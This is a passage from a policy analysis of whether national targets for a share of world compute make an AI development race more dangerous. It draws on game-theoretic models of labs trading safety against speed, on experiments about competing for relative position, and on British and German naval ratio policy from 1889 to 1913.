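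If the loser receives 80% of the winner's benefit, e is 0.2 for teams that do not mind each other's gains (r = 0), 0.5 at r = 0.5, and 1 at r = 0.8. So e rises with r, the concern about a rival's gains that Grieco called k, but it is above zero even at r = 0, because losing brings a team less than winning.

### Leading, lagging and drawing level

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that watch each other over many periods. The states compete to use a technology that neither fully understands, and in each period each has a fixed chance of learning more. A state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that has mastered the technology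 can use it without risk.

Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on the enmity between the rivals and how capable the lagging state is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners on safety, it holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to try to win, and the danger falls if it draws level. The most dangerous case is therefore a hostile rival that is behind but could still win. Compute alone does not determine whether a country is such a rival, because a country with few chips may still learn quickly from the leader's methods.

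Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the strongest version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither does so until one has mastered the technology. An improvement that lowers the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total risk over the race. Further improvements reduce the total risk, and they start to help sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

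### The price of compute and the number of firms

Players in these two models are assigned their capability, but in the model by Jensen and colleagues they buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each player's chance of winning is its share of all players' total performance. Performance grows with the compute devoted to it, raised to the power β, and safety grows with its own compute, raised to the power α. Higher performance also makes safety harder to achieve, and the parameter θ sets how much harder.

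If a player doubles the compute it spends on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 29% if θ is 2. For identical players, a higher price of compute therefore makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. It is unclear which case applies to AI, because researchers have studied how performance grows with compute far more than how safety does.

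A small subsidy to one player can lower safety, whereas a very large one pushes the probability of a safe outcome towards 100%, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured player can spend its cheap compute on safety. But this result assumes a fixed reward for winning. A country that also valued more powerful AI for its own sake would have a reason to keep making its AI more powerful even without rivals.

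Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. When the number of firms is below a critical level, giving each firm more resources makes the race faster but safer. Above that level, extra resources add to the risk, and firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the university where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it might as well try to win.

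Whether more compute threatens safety thus depends on how many competitors share it and on how hard it becomes to make AI safe as performance improves.

### Three labs and a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition for first place. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research to make its models more capable.

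The three labs differ from a single cautious developer in two ways. They compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, or about 2.5 over a year. They also share the risk, because a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. Yet each lab weighs only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

Delay gives safety research more time, so another month of it usually lowers the total hazard. Gan asks how large that reduction has to be before a lab accepts the delay. With N labs, a monthly discount rate d, a contest sensitivity κ, and a prize that makes up a fraction π of everything at stake, a racing lab requires

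Nd + κ(N − 1)π

In the main calibration this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that sets one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint payoff requires only d, or 0.25%. The prize does not enter this calculation because some lab will win it anyway.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
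| Each lab weighs all the hazard it creates but still competes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule thus cuts the risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of this gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Ending the contest alone closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab already weighs the full hazard of its own research, ending the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one also weakens the other.

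Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

| Contest's part of the risk gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the contest sensitivity so that they choose that share. He also assumes what fraction of the stakes the prize represents, the discount rate, and a doubling of compute every six months. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%.

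The 91% therefore applies only if labs race this hard in the face of this much danger. If the danger is smaller, they need less reason to race. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to explain the racing without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, which fall below that threshold. He argues that risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. That seems right, but the contest's importance still depends on a number that nobody can measure.

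The common rule is also extreme, since 0.06% of compute is close to a halt. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the risk falls from 75% to 47%. This gain is smaller, but a government might conceivably seek it.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If only one lab adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals also slow down, cutting their shares from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, complete open source works as well as the common rule, because no lab can get ahead if all publish their findings at once. But real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

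### The White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

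The accord does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot (2026) reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* that Trump backed more data centres at the same time.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could still lower the risk if audits lead labs to do more safety research. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would then fall only to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

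The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the accord changes safety effort but leaves labs free to choose their speed. Audits could slow labs in ways the model omits, for instance if a bad report delayed a release or frightened customers. But neither effect seems likely to be large, because the accord does not require the results to be published and sets no penalties.

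### Slowing down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot respond to a rival's restraint with its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's top speed is 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of this knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

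In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time, λ, is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The two firms can both race, or they can both "pace", which means keeping level with safety knowledge. Of these two outcomes, only racing is stable if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is stable if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits either can happen, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

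This result is more hopeful than Gan's, because firms may hold back without a binding rule if they can see each other and the danger is high enough. But if each firm can hide a new model for some time, pacing in the middle range survives only if that time is short. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models restraint between countries. A follower starts six months behind a leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries agree to pause, their compute keeps growing, so the later one of them cheats, the faster its secret programme advances. A follower that started cheating after one year of the pause would need 8.6 months to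 catch up, and one that started after two years would need 5.7 months.

As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify that research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.

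These dates depend on values that Gan made up for survival, control and monitoring, so only their direction deserves much weight. The standard of success is also low, because at the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A government might not sign an agreement under which a determined cheat would probably succeed. The model also leaves out the risk that inspections expose military secrets.

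### A share target inside these models

None of these models includes a target for a share of world compute, but one could be added to each. Moving chips from safety research to capability research doesn't increase a country's share of compute, so a target could harm safety only indirectly, through the reward for winning, the number of competitors or the price of compute.

Governments would enlarge the prize if they tried to raise their country's share by promising the leading lab contracts, cheap power or protection from foreign rivals. In Gan's main calibration, the prize is worth three times what a lab otherwise has at stake, and the risk is 75%. If the prize were worth nine times that stake, labs would put 95% of their compute into capability research and the risk would rise to 81%. If the prize and the stake were worth the same, labs would put 8% into capability research and the risk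 would fall to 49%. Changing how strongly a head start affects the result has a similar effect.

A target may also make governments mind a rival's success more. As calculated above, a target of 15% of world compute implies an r of 0.18, and a target of one third implies 0.5. We can use these values in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams that know nothing about capabilities, µ = 0.5, and a loser that gets 80% of the winner's benefit. The probability of disaster is then zero without a target, about 9% with the 15% target and 50% with the one-third target. Other values of µ and b would change these probabilities, but a higher r never lowers the risk.

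The effect is milder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose a target adds a reward for being ahead, so that α and β both rise by 1. In the example above, the lower limit stays at 0.5 and the upper limit rises from 1 to 1.5. Pacing is possible at the same levels of danger as before, but racing is now stable at some levels that previously ruled it out. The countries also need to see more of each other's work for pacing to survive. At a λ of 0.9, the longest delay in revealing new models that still allows pacing falls by about two-thirds.

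All three calculations assume that holding more compute makes a country much more likely to win, but in Gan's model, four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research. In Jensen and colleagues' contest, with β again at 0.5, a country with nine times its rival's compute holds 90% of the total but has only a 75% chance of winning. Nine times is roughly Parrack's estimate of the American advantage over China. If the rival doubles its compute, the leader's chance falls to 68%, which is a real loss but perhaps too small to justify taking much more risk. Extra compute helps more if small leads decide the result, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races are usually more dangerous.

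A country can also raise its share by attracting data centres that would otherwise be built elsewhere. If Microsoft builds in Portugal instead of Virginia and the same labs rent the chips, each lab has the same compute and the same chance of winning the prize as before. A racing lab in Gan's model still requires 8.3% a month before it accepts delay. Europe's share by location rises without changing the race. The race would change if the host government could reserve the chips for its own companies or cut off the labs that use them.

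A compute-share goal matters more if the chips support a new frontier lab. Adding a fourth lab to Gan's model raises the required reduction from 8.3% to 10.6% a month and capability research from 50% to 95% of compute. But a national project might not behave like the other labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because private firms respond with more care.

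If chips are scarce, competing targets also raise chip prices. Under Jensen and colleagues' rule, higher prices could help or harm safety, depending on θ. A government that subsidises chips to meet its target shields its own labs from the price increase and shifts more of it onto other buyers.

Targets could also affect agreements to slow down. In Gan's companion paper, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A parity target would therefore make a pause harder to sustain. A target that preserves the leader's advantage gives the leader more time to respond but may leave the follower with less reason to cooperate. If the leader expects 55% of control over the outcome of an open race instead of half, the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9,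 and at 60% it lasts 2.9. Competition for shares could shorten a pause even if neither side gained on the other. If that competition made compute double every three months instead of six, the agreement would last 10.9 months.

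## Experiments on people who compete for relative position

In the models of AI races, competitors weigh the risk of a disaster against the reward for coming first. Experiments can test whether people do this, and whether they will give up some of their own gain to get ahead of someone else. The most direct evidence on safety comes from an online experiment in which pairs of people raced to develop a technology. Surveys about trade and older experiments with business students don't cover safety, but they help show how much people care about relative position.

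### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

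Each round paid a small amount, and choosing Unsafe always paid more. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

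These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. In the 60% group, if one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, but each can expect only 27 units. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 units each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

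Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both risk groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

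The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that account for nationality and the pairing of players. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

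### Responses to the opponent

The main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions failed. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people. A positive coefficient means a player was more likely to choose Unsafe.

| Regression | Opponent chose Unsafe last round | Each step ahead of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p = 0.06) |
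| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.11) |
| With interactions and first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The opponent's last move had the clearest effect. Its coefficient of 0.863 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. But the coefficient is much smaller in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to play Unsafe more than others throughout the race. Part of the apparent reply to the opponent may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading these figures as the causal effect of one move on the next.

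The evidence on falling behind is weaker, because the coefficient changes sign between regressions and is significant at the 5% level in only one. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it means that being one step further behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same regression gives +0.17, so being further ahead goes with slightly more risk. The claim in the paper's title therefore seems to apply to careful players who are falling behind, not to players who are already taking risks.

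Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly affect which strategies players copy, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is to always play Unsafe. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then repeat the opponent's last move. At 90%, it is the same except that the first move is Safe. The model fits the data best when earnings hardly affect what players copy, so much of the observed behaviour looks like noise.

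The experiment's most important limit as evidence about share targets is that every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules. No group played without a rival or for a prize that depended only on a player's own progress. The experiment can suggest how people behave within a race, but it cannot show how much of their risk-taking the competition caused.

### Giving up profit to beat a competitor

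The psychologist Morton Deutsch did change the goal. In studies from 1958 and 1960, described in *Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996), he told some players to do better than their opponents and others to do the best they could for themselves. Both players ended up worse off when they tried to beat each other.

People may compete even without such an instruction. In a 1959 game by Alvin Scodel and colleagues, a player who chose black earned 3 points if the other player also chose black and 1 if the other chose red. A player who chose red earned 3 or 0 in the same two cases. Choosing red never earned a player more than choosing black would have, but it was the only way to finish ahead. In 20 of 22 pairs, the two players both chose red more often than they both chose black. If r, the weight a player puts on a rival's gain, exceeds one third, red is always the better choice.

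People seem to compete more for relative position when they have information about their rival. David Messick and Warren Thorngate (1967) told players to earn as much as possible in a game where both did best by cooperating. About a third of the players who saw only their own earnings chose the competitive option. Among those who also saw the other player's earnings, almost 90% of the last 20 choices were competitive. Mistrust could explain part of this, because the competitive option was also the best reply to a competitive opponent.

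Armstrong and Collopy tested how information affected the decisions of 1,016 people, most of them MBA students. In the basic version, subjects set the price of a new product. A low price would earn their firm $40 million over five years and a high price $80 million. The groups differed in what they read about a competitor.

| Information about the competitor | Its profit if the subject's price is low | Its profit if the subject's price is high | Subjects who chose the low price |
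|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14% |
| A low price causes it a heavy loss | −$100 million | $40 million | 34% |
| Only a low price keeps it behind | $20 million | $160 million | 60% |

In both versions with a competitor, the low price costs the subject's firm $40 million and the competitor $140 million. It therefore appeals to anyone whose r is above 40/140, or 0.29. A target of about 22% of world compute implies an r of 0.29. Under the formula, the two versions should produce the same result, so the jump from 34% to 60% suggests that people also value being first for its own sake. But when Armstrong and Collopy extended the forecast to 20 years, the order reversed: 45% chose the low price in the first version and 30% in the second. They had no explanation for the change.

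A low price might increase profits later by driving the competitor out. To test this explanation, Armstrong and Collopy asked subjects to choose between two managers based on past results. Subjects could keep only one manager, and the two managers' divisions would now sell for almost the same amount. Of 167 subjects, 43% kept the manager who had earned less profit but had done better against the competitor. Hopes of later profit cannot easily explain that choice, although this was a hypothetical exercise in a classroom.

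Subjects who read an article recommending that firms cut prices to build volume and reduce costs faster than their competitors were also more likely to make the less profitable choice (59%, compared with 45% of those who had not read it). In a separate comparison, a neutral description of the same idea made no difference. If officials react the same way, they might respond more to arguments for racing than to facts about how an early lead can grow.

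The goals in these experiments mostly came from the subjects themselves. Armstrong and Collopy also cite a simulation in which a market-share goal produced lower profits than a stability goal when demand was cyclical. Their own evidence on stated goals comes from 20 large American companies whose managers an economist interviewed in the 1940s and 1950s. The more a company's pricing goals emphasised market share, the lower its return on investment tended to be (correlation −0.43 for 1947–1955). Four of the six companies that aimed only at market share later failed or were sold because of poor performance, while all four that aimed only at profit survived.

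This comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The companies that aimed only at market share included a steelmaker, a meatpacker and a maker of cans, while the profit-seekers included DuPont and General Electric. Differences between industries could account for much of the result, especially since the correlation was even stronger in 1938–1946, before the interviews. *Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2006) adds 12 newer studies and again concludes that such goals harm firms, particularly when managers receive information about competitors' market shares.

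Lost profit is a poor proxy for lost safety, because the low prices that reduce profit also benefit customers. A race to build data centres could likewise make computing cheaper for everyone who uses it. The experiments are more useful as evidence that many people will pay to improve their relative position, even when no one threatens them.

### Surveys on relative gains

Surveys can show whether the public judges deals between countries in the same way. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans from a nationally representative panel about a trade policy. They randomly told each person that both countries would gain jobs, that the United States would gain jobs and its partner would lose them, or the reverse.

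On average, people did not mind the partner's gain. Support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one of the two versions where America gained and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People cared far more about American jobs. When the policy eliminated one American job and created 1,000 abroad, 78% opposed it.

The average combines two groups that responded in opposite ways. People who scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone prefers hierarchy to equality, supported the policy more if the partner lost jobs, while people who scored low preferred the version in which both countries gained. Those who had said months earlier that trade helps one country's jobs while hurting the other's also supported the policy more when the partner lost. Relative to its effect on everyone else, a gain for the partner reduced their odds of stronger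 support by about 44%.

About half the sample held this zero-sum view of trade. Wording a compute goal as a share might encourage a similar view of compute. Mutz and Kim's experiment cannot show that it would, because they measured people's beliefs and did not try to change them.

People's concern for relative gains may also depend on who the partner is. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that the importance of relative gains varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people cared about relative gains when the countries stood to gain, but only about their own side's result when the countries stood to lose. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, ran a survey experiment during the trade war between the United States and China. When both sides gained, people wanted their own country to gain more. The contrast with Mutz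 and Kim's average result fits the idea that the rival matters, though the two surveys' questions also differed.

Some opposition to a partner's larger gain may instead reflect concern for fairness. In a national survey of Americans, *Fair Play* (2020) found the most support for trade deals with equal concessions and benefits, especially when equal benefits matched what each side produced. Respondents did not judge fairness by relative gains alone, although their judgments were biased towards their own country. Someone who rejects a lopsided deal as unfair might accept an equal one, but a government determined to keep 70% of world compute would not.

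None of these surveys concerned AI, and none tested whether describing its development as a race with China changes support for safety rules.

### From individuals to governments

Governments differ from the players in the race experiment in ways that could make them safer or more reckless. They can negotiate, inspect each other's facilities and take months over a decision, while Fernández Domingos and Han's players were anonymous and had two minutes for each move. Players could earn a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session, and might have been more careful with more to lose. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. If setbacks had harmed the other players too, some might have chosen Safe more often to protect them, but a government that bears only part of the damage has less reason to prevent it.

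Expertise may not remove the urge to compete. In Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiments, 38% of students with the least management training made the less profitable choice, compared with 55% of those with the most. The researchers did not assign the training at random, and the groups received different mixes of questions, so the training may not explain the difference. Still, the result gives little reason to think professional decision-makers are free of this urge.

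None of these experiments compares a share goal with an absolute goal in a race that includes a safety choice. A small change to Fernández Domingos and Han's game would allow this comparison. Suppose the race always lasts nine rounds. Players in one group win a prize for reaching 11 steps, and players in another win it for taking at least 55% of the two players' combined steps. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, either goal requires four Unsafe moves. If the opponent also makes four Unsafe moves, the absolute goal still requires four, but the share goal requires Unsafe in all nine rounds. Both players can win under the absolute goal but not under the share goal. A third group with a share goal of 45%, which both players could meet by always choosing Safe, would help separate the effect of stating a goal as a share from the effect of setting it above half.

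## Naval ratios from 1889 to 1936: a spur to racing and a basis for a treaty

Governments set arms goals as ratios long before AI. Before 1914, Britain and Germany each chose a ratio for its own navy, and they entered a famous arms race. From 1922 to 1936, the main naval powers kept to ratios they had agreed by treaty, and for most of that time they built almost no battleships. These cases help show whether relative goals make rivals build more. They offer little evidence on safety investment, which has no close counterpart in battleships.

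### The two-power standard

In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that the fleet should at least equal those of any two other countries. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he presented this "two-power standard" as the idea behind his predecessors' speeches. But the standard had become more expensive to meet, because Europe had once had only one other considerable naval power and now four or five countries were spending heavily. Parliament agreed to pay for ten battleships and 60 smaller ships.

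The standard amounted to a target share for Britain of 50% of the three largest navies combined. It required Britain to add one ship for every ship that either of the next two powers added.

One member of Parliament objected that a larger fleet loses more value each year. By his figures in Hansard, the plan would raise the fleet's value in 1895 from £39.5 million to £49.5 million, so Britain would have to spend much more each year to maintain it at that level. France and Russia kept building. In December 1893 another speaker in Hansard compared the British fleet with theirs and said the country expected at least equality with the two combined. The government adopted a second large programme that winter. France and Russia had their own reasons to build, including their new alliance, so the sequence does not prove that the British standard provoked them.

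### Tirpitz's two-thirds

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, secured laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battleship fleet. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) puts the planned ratio of German to British capital ships, the largest warships, at 2:3. Tirpitz hoped that a fleet of this size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would then accept Germany as an equal world power.

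A draft memo from his office, which German History in Documents and Images publishes as *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), explains the reasoning. Britain had no army to protect it if it lost its home fleet, so it would avoid a battle that put that fleet at risk. The first law gave Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's, and the second would raise this to two-thirds. The memo argues that Britain would struggle to respond by building more ships because its fleet was already so large. By 1920 Britain would have to replace ships amounting to nearly three times the whole German fleet under the first law, and it already had trouble finding sailors.

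The plan thus depended on the rival failing to respond. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that the British had made a similar mistake in doubting that Germany could build a first-class fleet on its limited budget. In 1911, after Britain had responded, Vice Admiral Eduard von Capelle still expected Britain to ask for an alliance. Capelle (1911), in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet*, advised waiting patiently until Germany had carried out its naval law.

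### Four ships become eight

HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in December 1906, outclassed every earlier battleship. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this removed Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Both sides now counted mainly battleships of the new type, called dreadnoughts, and the faster battle cruisers.

Britain's Liberal government at first tried restraint. According to Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, Britain laid down three, three and two large armoured ships in the three financial years from 1906–07, while Germany laid down one, five and five. Britain could meet the two-power standard without matching this pace because it still had a large lead in older ships.

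The restraint ended on 16 March 1909, when Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, presented his budget. A year earlier, the government had expected Germany to have nine of the new ships in early 1911, against 12 British ones. But Germany had since started collecting guns and materials for four more ships ahead of schedule. McKenna estimated that Germany might have 13 in 1911 and 17 by April 1912. He asked for four ships and the power to order four more, which would give Britain 20. He said Britain could not set the limits of its navy in advance because they had to be "fixed by the progress of foreign Powers" (Hansard, 1909).

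The Conservative opposition campaigned with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait." In July the government confirmed all eight, and McKenna also cited plans by Austria and Italy to build four large ships each. Winston Churchill, who had argued in cabinet for four, later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight.

The forecast was badly wrong. McKenna had feared that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by a date in early 1912. A list of ships in Hansard (1912) shows that about a month before that date, at the end of February, Germany had commissioned nine. Britain had completed 15, and none of the four extra ships was among them. McKenna had reacted to what German industry could do. In two years, German yards had gone from almost no slipways large enough for a dreadnought to 14, and nobody in London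 could be sure how fast they would build. A country that ties its goal to a rival's strength may therefore base its building on the highest plausible estimate of that strength.

### A margin of 60%

Churchill took over the navy in October 1911 and dropped the two-power standard the following March. He argued in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* that the standard had made sense when the two next-strongest navies belonged to France and Russia, which might have fought Britain together. By 1912, he said, the danger came from one country, and people had started counting the United States to justify the ships Britain wanted. He replaced the standard with a target of 60% superiority over Germany in dreadnoughts, which he said the Admiralty had already followed in recent years.

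If Germany kept to its existing law and built 12 ships over six years, Britain would build 21, plus two more for every ship Germany added. Britain's sensitivity to an extra German ship (r in the discussion of relative gains above) was therefore 2.

The table gives the number of capital ships in each year's programme, leaving out those that British colonies and dominions paid for.

| Financial year | Britain | Germany |
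|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

From 1909–10 onwards, the British programmes totalled 27 ships and the German ones 17, a margin of 59%, so British building followed the ratio closely. German building did not follow British building in the same way, and Germany stayed at four ships when Britain went from two to eight. Tirpitz's goal worked in practice as an absolute target. He had written it into law as a number of ships with replacement dates, which protected it from annual budget fights.

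Germany amended its naval law in 1912, after a crisis with France and Britain over Morocco, to add two ships. Churchill then asked Parliament for more money, and Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys* records him calling the new German law the direct cause.

Britain's goal of a fleet 1.6 times the size of Germany's and Germany's goal of a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's could not both be met. If both governments had adjusted to each other every year, the race would have had no end, and each round of replies would have multiplied both fleets by 1.6 × 2/3, or about 1.07. But the goals were only slightly incompatible, since Britain's margin would have left Germany with 62.5% of British strength and Tirpitz wanted 66.7%.

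The ratio covered the number of ships but not their size. The Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4* puts the cost of *Dreadnought* at £1.85 million and that of *Queen Elizabeth*, planned in 1912, at £4 million. British naval spending rose from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to a planned £46.3 million in 1913–14. In Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, Churchill blames the latest increase on larger crews, bigger ships, oil fuel and rising prices, since less dreadnought construction fell due that year than in either of the previous two. He also complains that a 30-knot ship had no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship had over a 17-knot one, though it might cost twice as much.

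### The Haldane talks and the building holiday

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany went to war. Britain feared that neutrality would leave France exposed, so it would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany would not give up its new navy law without a promise of neutrality. Bönker thinks the talks were bound to fail, since neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage and Tirpitz could block any deal.

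Churchill then publicly offered that Britain would build no capital ships in 1913 if Germany built none. Germany was due to begin three that year and Britain five. He repeated the idea twice in 1913, for the four British and two German ships due the following year.

The offer was fair to Germany by Churchill's account of naval war. He said that governments compare navies by percentages in peacetime, but that battles work by subtraction. If 16 ships fight 10 and the sides lose ships one for one, the stronger side has six left. If 32 fight 20, it has 12 left. The weaker side is therefore better off when both fleets are smaller and the ratio stays the same.

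Berlin still refused, for several reasons described by Maurer (2014). The German government wanted a political agreement before any limit on ships, and it suspected a trick to wreck its navy law. Tirpitz feared that a pause would encourage his opponents in the Reichstag, the German parliament, and put shipyard workers out of work. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such a deal was possible only between allies. Many in London also disliked the plan, including senior diplomats who thought a show of determination would work better.

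Maurer, writing in a magazine devoted to Churchill, takes the offer as sincere, while Bönker calls the later talk of naval holidays strictly propaganda. The German ambassador reported at the time that Churchill meant the offer seriously. But Churchill also needed to satisfy Liberals who wanted lower spending, and even an offer he expected Germany to reject would have done that.

The two governments came to agree on a ratio, but competitive building continued. In early 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that a British superiority of 16 to 10 was acceptable, and Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany* records a question about whether competitive building could now stop. The Spectator reported Churchill's view that the governments had reached the same opinion independently and had made no bargain. He declined to use Tirpitz's remark to press Germany to stop building, because he expected a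 refusal and a quarrel.

### Did the ratios drive the race?

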